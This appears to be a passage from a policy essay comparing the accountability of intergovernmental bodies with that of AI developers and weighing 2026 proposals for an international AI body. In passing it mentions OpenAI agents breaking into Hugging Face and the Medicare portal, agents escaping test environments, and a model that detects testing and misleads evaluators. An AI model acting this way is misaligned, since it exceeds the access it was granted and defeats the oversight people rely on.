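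In November 2011 lawyers submitted claims to the UN on behalf of about 5,000 victims. They asked for clean water and sanitation, an apology, and compensation of $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. The UN replied 15 months later, in February 2013, that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters. It hardly explained why claims about leaking sewage would involve such a review.

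The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission to hear this sort of complaint, but nobody had set it up. In October 2013 victims therefore sued in New York, in *Georges v. United Nations*. The American government told the court that the UN was immune, and a judge dismissed the case in January 2015. The victims argued on appeal that the UN's immunity treaty also obliges it to provide some other way of settling such claims, and that it could not keep the immunity while ignoring the obligation. On 18 August 2016 the appeal court rejected this too, holding that the UN was immune even if it had not met that obligation.

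Embarrassment partly achieved what the lawyers could not. That same month the press published a report by Philip Alston, an independent expert who advised the UN on human rights and poverty. He called the UN's legal position morally unconscionable. On 1 December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to the Haitian people for the UN's role, but he did not accept legal liability. He announced a plan to raise $400 million over two years, about half to fight cholera and improve sanitation, and the rest to help the people who had suffered most.

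The money was to come from voluntary contributions by governments, but most governments did not contribute. By 2020 the UN had raised about 5% of it, or roughly $20 million, according to a group of its own human rights experts. If all of that had gone to the families of the dead, they would have received about $2,000 each.

There are serious reasons to keep the victims' claims against the UN out of a New York court and to limit the payments, but they don't explain why the UN could not give the victims a hearing of its own. Paying every victim what the lawyers asked for would have cost about $41 billion, more than five times what the UN spent each year on all its peacekeeping, and governments might have stopped sending peacekeepers anywhere. Immunity also prevents any one country's judges from controlling an organisation that belongs to 193 states, most of which would not want American judges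 to have that control.

### The Ombudsperson for the sanctions list

The UN treated a much smaller group of complainants considerably better. Since 1999 a Security Council committee has kept a list of people and organisations that it links to the Taliban or, later, al-Qaida. Every state must freeze the assets of those listed. For years people on the list could not see the evidence or ask anyone independent to review it, and they usually had to persuade a government to raise their case.

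Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went on the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001. He could not sue the Council, so he challenged the European regulation that carried out its decision. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer it. The judges held that the European Union could not freeze a man's property without respecting his basic rights, even at the Security Council's request, but they claimed no power over the UN itself.

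The Council relies on states to enforce its sanctions, and European governments could no longer be sure that their courts would allow this. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to come off the sanctions list. The first, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, started work in 2010.

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments for at least four months, then spends two months or more discussing the case with the person who asked for the review. At first she could only set out her observations, but since 2011 she has made a recommendation. If she recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee votes unanimously to keep him on it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, 11 years after he went on it.

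The Ombudsperson's office is not a court, and applicants may never see the secret evidence against them. The Ombudsperson herself sees it only if a government agrees to show her. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use her office. Still, this process is far more than the Haitians got, and the difference has little to do with how badly each group had suffered. The Security Council needed its sanctions enforced, and Kadi's lawyers had found that a court could block enforcement. The Haitians had no similar leverage, because the UN could leave their claims unanswered without any court's cooperation.

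The same approach might sometimes work against an AI developer. A Bulgarian court may have trouble reaching OpenAI, but it can reach the Bulgarian companies that resell or build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI might change a practice to keep those companies as customers. Kenya's courts could try this too, but they would have less leverage.

### Companies and intergovernmental bodies compared

| | The World Bank and the UN | A frontier developer |
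|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Treaties between states | Company law and private investment; no affected public has authorised it |
| Mandate | Set out in a treaty, which is hard to amend | Mostly whatever its directors choose within the law, which they can change in an afternoon |
| Funding | Member states, plus loans and investment income at the Bank | Investors and customers |
| Who can remove its leaders | The Bank's Board can dismiss its president; the UN Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General | Directors, whom a foundation appoints at OpenAI and a trust mostly chooses at Anthropic |
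| Exposure to lawsuits | Almost none for the UN; limited for IFC since *Jam* | Ordinary courts, if the claimant can find one that will hear the case |
| Duties to publish | Mainly its own disclosure policy, which its governing body can change | California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, plus whatever it promises |
| Freedom to leave | A state can leave the Bank or, like Tanzania, cancel a project; a villager can do neither | A customer can cancel; a hospital patient exposed to an attack cannot |
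| Speed | 651 days for the Tanzanian complaint, though the Security Council can act within days | Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in under five hours |

Companies look better in the table on lawsuits and duties to publish than many people would expect. The table also shows that speed has little to do with who holds the power, since the Security Council can freeze a person's assets in days but took a decade to offer a proper review.

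A government that funds an organisation can threaten to stop, but the villagers in Tanzania never had that option. In Haiti, the governments that had it used it mainly by not contributing to the UN's fund. The UN asked for donations, whereas a company that loses in court has to pay out of its own assets.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Both kinds of institution have obvious faults, so it would help to have a test of legitimacy that does not assume either one passes. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed one in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They define legitimacy as the right to rule. A legitimate institution is morally justified in issuing rules and trying to get people to follow them, and people have a reason to respect those rules even when they dislike a particular one.

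They reject two simple tests. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones may have little choice. Global democracy is too much to ask, since nobody knows how to create it at present, which is close to what Dahl thought. Their own standard falls in between:

1. Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
2. It does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating the most basic human rights.
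3. It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
4. It does not show a consistent gap between what it does and the goals and procedures it claims to have.
5. It gives outsiders reliable enough information to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals as well as its performance.

The World Bank and the UN satisfy the consent condition fairly easily but do worse on integrity. The UN promotes the rule of law around the world but refused to give thousands of Haitians a hearing, and IFC's board set up a watchdog and then overruled it. Neither failure makes the whole organisation illegitimate, because Buchanan and Keohane look for patterns of failure and also ask what would replace the institution. Haiti might have been worse off in other ways without peacekeepers, but the UN's refusal lasted six years, which is too long to count as a lapse.

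Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions that make rules, so it applies to an AI developer at most when the company makes decisions such as how much risk of a cyberattack hospitals have to live with. For those decisions, the first condition, the ongoing consent of democratic governments, is the hardest to meet. Democratic governments let OpenAI operate, and the EU attaches conditions, but they have not authorized the company to make these decisions for them. Kenya has not even given OpenAI permission to operate in a form that it could later withdraw.

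Developers have more to say about comparative benefit. In February, for example, Anthropic argued that less careful companies would set the pace if it stopped. But Anthropic also decided which alternatives were feasible. Its rewrite also exposes a weakness in the integrity condition, since a company can close the gap between its promises and its conduct by promising less.

The fifth condition depends on outsiders with the time and skill to use the information. Erman and Furendal recount that scholars once hoped campaign groups would do this in global governance, acting as watchdogs and getting citizens' concerns heard. The Oakland Institute did so for the Tanzanian villagers. Erman and Furendal point out that the most prominent non-state actors in AI are the companies themselves. A Bulgarian patient therefore has fewer such allies than a villager in a dispute with the World Bank.

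### Participation, reasons and review

Global administrative law offers a more practical test. Administrative law lets a citizen challenge a decision by a tax office or a planning department. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), the lawyers Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued that much of what international organisations do is also administration, and that similar principles were starting to apply to it. The three most relevant here are that people affected by a decision should be able to take part before it is final, that the decision-maker should give reasons, and that someone else should be able to review the result. Kingsbury and his colleagues included some private bodies that regulate others, so an AI developer is not excluded simply because it is private.

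| | Tanzania | Haiti | Sanctions list since 2011 | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | The Panel met villagers, and management had to consult them on its plan | Victims submitted claims but got no hearing | None before listing, to stop people moving their money; discussions with the Ombudsperson afterwards | None for people who were not invited |
| Reasons | A public report and a public reply | A brief letter | A summary of the case | The company's own safety report |
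| Review | By the Panel, which advises the Board | None | By the Ombudsperson, whom the committee can overrule only with difficulty | By a committee of the OpenAI Foundation |

The sanctions list is useful for AI because it shows that an urgent or secret decision can still be reviewed afterward. The Council doesn't warn a suspected financier of terrorism before it freezes his money, but he can contest the freeze later. Commerce could have given Anthropic and its foreign customers the same chance after it restricted Fable 5 in June. For a decision to release a model, though, affected people would have to participate beforehand.

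One objection is that procedures like these may mostly help people who can already afford lawyers. Carol Harlow, a British public lawyer, warned in 2006 that the principles of global administrative law are largely Western and could work against developing countries. Kadi was wealthy and had good lawyers, which fits the objection. The Inspection Panel is some evidence against it, because it is free to use, requires no lawyer and accepts letters in Swahili.

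Another objection is that good procedure can make a bad institution look respectable, because an organisation could consult everyone and explain itself well while continuing to do harm. The handling of the Tanzanian complaint included participation, reasons and review, and the villagers still rejected the outcome. The principles therefore need Buchanan and Keohane's conditions alongside them.

### Which is easier to hold to account?

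If an attacker used an OpenAI model to shut down the hospital in Bulgaria and the patient was badly hurt, she could at least try to sue OpenAI, despite the problems of jurisdiction, liability and proof. If the model had leaked from a UN laboratory, she would probably lose before any judge looked at the evidence. The company is the better defendant for someone seeking compensation for harm already suffered, though the Gujarati villagers' experience suggests that her chances would be modest in either case.

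An intergovernmental body gives people more say in the rules than a company does. Bulgaria, for example, has a vote in the UN General Assembly but not on OpenAI's board. Its government can ask for a mandate to change, oppose a budget or nominate an official, and Bulgarians can vote that government out. This gives citizens only weak influence, and those who did not choose their rulers have even less. Still, citizens don't have to wait for something to go wrong before using this influence, as they would with a lawsuit.

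Making an organization answerable to courts partly conflicts with keeping it free from one country's control. American courts can discipline OpenAI because it is an American company, but that also gives Americans more control over it than anyone else has. The UN's immunity protects it from such one-sided control, but it also protected the UN from claims by people it had harmed in Haiti. States could avoid much of this problem by keeping the immunity and creating an independent tribunal with money set aside to pay its awards. They had agreed to something like this tribunal for Haiti six years before the first case of cholera, but it was never set up.

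## Proposals for an international AI body

States have not given any international body power over AI developers or created a tribunal to hear complaints about them. By December 2026 they had set up a scientific panel and an annual conference at the UN, and some had linked their national testing institutes. Two declarations that autumn called for more but left enforcement for later.

### What exists already

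In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, which it did in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

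The Panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. For example, it can describe how agents escape from test environments but can't tell OpenAI to stop training them. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) explains that the Panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can demand a developer's test results or penalise it for withholding them.

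The national institutes have more practical experience. Their network began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya therefore has its own seat, while Bulgaria takes part only through the EU. Members of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, develop testing methods together, and one joint exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Swahili. But the network can't require a developer to hand over a model, and most of its members can't do so at home either.

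### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a one-page appeal. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
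2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability.

Press counts of the signatories differ. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* ("22 states support the call to keep artificial intelligence 'under human control'") counts 22 states, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 and the European Commission. The Finnish text of 21 September has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is the Commission's president, so the list covers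 20 states. Together these states have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population. William Ruto signed for Kenya. Bulgaria is represented only through the Commission.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. It calls for "mandatory" tests from companies without saying who would make them mandatory. The proposed institution would only convene states when a model crossed a threshold, and the states would then have to agree on what to do.

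The two sponsors also had different ideas about where to put the institution. According to DCNews, citing an interview with Politico, Stubb would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but didn't want people to reject the idea just because it carried the UN's name. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take it up. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI high on the agenda, according to Libnanews (2026).

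### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered leaders and company executives, some by video, to agree on another text. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time companies signed alongside governments. The list below comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) ("Countries and technology giants joined forces for AI safety").

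| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
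| Other organisations | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |
| Some of those missing | The United States, China, Britain, France, India | The United States, China, Britain, Japan, Google, Meta |

The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their governments are not on the list. Both texts remain open to new signatures.

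The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, clearer responsibilities, and early warning of serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) ("Macron brings governments and technology companies together to promote safety") reports, citing a French communiqué, that developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and build in ways to shut the models down. Non-sensitive results will go into a public repository. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

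The last promise could help the Bulgarian patient more than anything else in either text, because it might eventually give her someone to sue. But Libnanews notes that the communiqué contains no timetable or penalties, and BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The French presidency somewhat overstated the communiqué's novelty by calling it the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from companies, since 16 companies had made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

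The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, in the version published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". This is true but convenient for the companies, because it counts them among the managers of the risks when they are also the main source.

### How nuclear inspectors get their authority

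The IAEA, Stubb's preferred model, began work in 1957. A member country has to open its reactors to inspectors only if it has signed a separate safeguards agreement, and most countries had to sign one after they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make any and to let the agency check all their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate about disarmament. Each government then makes its own power companies admit the inspectors.

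An inspection works roughly like this:

1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where.
2. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the declaration.
3. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation. Its benchmark for plutonium is 8 kilograms, about the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.
4. If inspectors find that the state has broken its agreement, the agency's head reports this to a board of 35 states.
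5. The board tells the state to put things right and reports it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.
6. The Security Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s, even though inspectors were visiting the country's declared sites. After the programme was discovered, the agency wrote the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to sign it.

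### Chips instead of plutonium

A copy of an AI model can be stolen on a few hard drives. Rost doubted the nuclear analogy because inspectors would have nothing physical to count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that inspectors could count the chips used to train models. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies. Each of the sensitive items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so by this measure chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment.

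A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only 40% of that is useful work. With 100,000 chips, it gets

100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The run then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A building with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. But if better methods halved the computing needed every year, then three years later a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 12,500 chips. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if such improvements were large or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

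He also describes a way to check chips without reading what is on them. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time, so the auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is being used for.

Counting chips could show fairly well whether anyone is training a very large model in secret, but it would show much less about whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal from a data centre that nobody was hiding, and a chip count there would have found no discrepancy. An AI agency would also need evaluators to test models and read incident logs, as the national institutes try to do now. A model that detects that it is being tested could still mislead them.

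### Consent, and what happens without it

A more serious difference is which countries have to consent. The five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose to offer, and the agency does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. The most dangerous AI models are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to work mainly there, and would need strong inspection powers in two of the countries where the IAEA's are weakest.

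North Korea's case shows the limits of international inspection when a state does not consent. In 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council for refusing access to two suspicious sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but they have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto similar sanctions over AI.

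Belfield would let only countries that joined his proposed agency and passed its checks import advanced chips. This would give Kenya or the United Arab Emirates a strong reason to join. It would have less effect on the United States, which designs the chips itself. Other countries have some leverage over the United States, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce them. But those governments seem unlikely to cut off their main ally to get inspectors into OpenAI.

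On 15 November the United States signed a declaration on the security of chips, energy and networks with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands and the Commission were expected to join. China had signed a statement at a Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The first priority in that statement, distributed by CNW (2025), was to make AI more accessible. The United States and China are evidently willing to sign international texts on AI, but so far neither has signed one that would let foreigners check its developers.

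A group of states could also refuse to let companies sell models that the agency had not examined. The EU can already take a model off its own market. A recent tax agreement shows how pressure from a powerful state could weaken such a policy. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large companies should pay at least 15% tax, and that if a home state charged less, others could collect the difference. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. After his government threatened to retaliate, the other countries agreed a year later to exempt American multinationals from the main rules.

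### A college of supervisors

Banking offers a lighter design that needs no treaty. An international bank has a home supervisor, usually in the country of its headquarters, and host supervisors in the other countries where it operates. These supervisors meet regularly in a supervisory college, chaired by the home supervisor, to exchange confidential information, agree on the bank's main risks and plan for a crisis. Each supervisor keeps its own legal powers, so a host concerned by what it learns can still restrict the bank's local business. After the financial crash of 2008, the G20 called for a college for every major cross-border bank.

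A college for OpenAI might have an American chair and members from the European Commission, Britain, Japan and Australia. If OpenAI had been required in August 2026 to tell its college promptly about the Medicare breach, an Australian official could have alerted Services Australia about four weeks before the company's email arrived.

Colleges of supervisors have failed too. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International was legally based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London, so no supervisor saw all of it. Several supervisors formed a college in the late 1980s, but they closed the bank only in July 1991, after years of enormous fraud. A college lets its members share what they know, but it can't make up for a home supervisor who knows too little. The American centre that tests AI models relies mostly on voluntary agreements, so an AI college could easily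 start with the same weakness.

A former OECD chief of staff also argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, works because its members are officials with roughly the same job, and that AI has no such group. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones can't investigate or punish companies. This is a good reason for a college to start small. The Commission already has such powers, and Australia plans to create a regulator with some of them, so the college could begin with a few members and admit other countries as they appoint officials who can represent them.

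Kenya might then wait a long time. The same thing happens in banking, where a foreign bank can dominate a small country's economy but earn hardly any of its profit there. Supervisors from such countries often get a seat only in the wider college, which receives less information than the core group. An AI college would need a rule that any state, even one without a seat, can ask it a question and get an answer.

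### Who votes on a threshold?

The Call does not specify who would set the thresholds at which states have to convene. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* suggests starting with rough verbal descriptions and refining them over time. Belfield notes that regulators use computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities because they often learn what it can do only after it has been trained. Scientists can help refine the descriptions and choose proxies, but they can't decide how much danger is acceptable, so that question has to be put to a vote.

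Suppose a proposal would bar developers from releasing a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities until outside evaluators have tested its safeguards. The table compares three rules for a vote on it among the UN's 193 member states. All three require a simple majority, and the third also gives the United States and China a veto because they host the leading developers. The population figures are again the UN's projections for 2026.

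| Who is in favour | One vote per state | Votes weighted by population | One vote per state, with two vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | Passes, 191 to 2 | Passes with 79% | Fails |
| Everyone except India | Passes, 192 to 1 | Passes with 82% | Passes |
| Only the 97 smallest states | Passes, 97 to 96 | Fails with less than 4% | Fails |
| Only the seven largest states | Fails, 7 to 186 | Passes with 51% | Fails |

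Giving each state one vote in an international AI body would favour small countries. The 97 smallest countries together have fewer people than the United States, and India would have the same vote as Bulgaria despite having about 220 times as many people. Small countries' votes could also be cheap to buy. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win small countries' support on the International Whaling Commission, and a government that wanted weak AI rules could offer them data centres in return for their votes.

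Weighting votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the votes between them, and Bulgaria less than a thousandth. The seven largest states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could together outvote all the others. Governments would cast the votes, and the Chinese government would cast about a sixth of them for people who can't remove it, which weakens the case that this system is the fairest to individuals.

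The veto favours the two host states and, through them, the developers. A host state that gained from a release while other countries bore nearly all the harm could block the threshold. France and Canada might also demand vetoes, since they host Mistral and Cohere. The argument for a veto is that the host states would probably not join without one, and that only they can easily make OpenAI or a Chinese developer obey.

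The EU avoids some of these problems by requiring two majorities. Most laws need the support of ministers from 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Worldwide, that would be 107 states with 5,396 million people. The United States and China together could not block a proposal. India and China would fall just short, because the other countries have 65.2% of the population. To block it, they would need one more country of about 16 million people.

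The double majority seems the best of the four options for adopting a threshold, but it would not give the body the power to send inspectors to California. It might be more realistic to let the double majority set the threshold and require each host state either to apply it or to publish its reasons for refusing. Other states could then decide whether to let the model into their markets. The United States could still refuse, but a hospital in Sofia would at least learn that a model on sale had failed a test most of the world had agreed on.

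### The Security Council hears the companies

On 23 September, two days after the Call, the Security Council held a briefing on AI. Its speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. An article in IPS Journal complains that the only outside voice was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Apart from member states' representatives, no speaker was a woman or came from civil society or the global South. Inviting the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, would have helped with most of these gaps.

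The Council had good reason to hear Altman and Amodei, who knew more than anyone else about what their agents had done over the summer. It would also be strange to hold the companies to account in a forum that never met them. But the session was a briefing rather than a hearing, because the Council had no independent report to check their account against and did not hear from anyone on Hugging Face's or Medicare's side. Kenya's president had just signed an appeal about the same risks, so an African speaker would not have been hard to find.

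Finlay had made a similar complaint about the G7 summit in June, where heads of state and technology executives took part but the rest of the world was left out. Her organisation, the Partnership on AI, has many technology companies as members, so she is not hostile to them. The Paris meeting included a wider group, among them researchers, campaigners and Sierra Leone's leader, but ten of the twenty signatories were companies.

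### Slow, captured or misused

The most common objection to a global body is that it would be too slow. The IAEA began work three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the treaty behind most of its inspections took another decade. An article in IPS Journal replies that governments move quickly when they want to. They founded the International Energy Agency about a year after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and in 1989 they created a task force against money laundering without waiting for a perfect design. However, both began as small groups of like-minded governments, and the United States wanted both. Speed will depend less on the UN's procedures than on the US and Chinese governments. In September, those two agreed to set up a channel between themselves for AI incidents, which is fast but doesn't inform other countries, such as Kenya.

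The objection that AI companies could capture an international agency is harder to answer. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand", and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies or used to. A new agency would hire from this group and depend on the companies for access to their models. It could reduce the risk of capture by taking money only from states and barring staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave. The IPS Journal article recommends a technical body like the one that monitors the OECD's treaty against bribery. That body writes a report on each country, and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block criticism of itself. The same rule would let an AI agency publish a report on American oversight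 of OpenAI over American objections.

Authoritarian governments might join the agency to steal models or learn how to attack with them, or they might try to use safety standards to impose censorship. Other governments might also use inspections to spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN arms inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Nuclear inspection has some protection against this because a state can reject individual inspectors. An AI agency could go further by testing models only on the developer's own computers and never holding their weights.

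A narrow mandate would deal with censorship better than excluding authoritarian governments, because China trains some of the most capable models and an agency without it could not reassure anyone in Washington. The Paris call concentrates on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control, and an agency could have authority over only those risks. A government that wanted a chatbot to stop criticising its president would then have to demand this itself and could not use an international standard to justify it.
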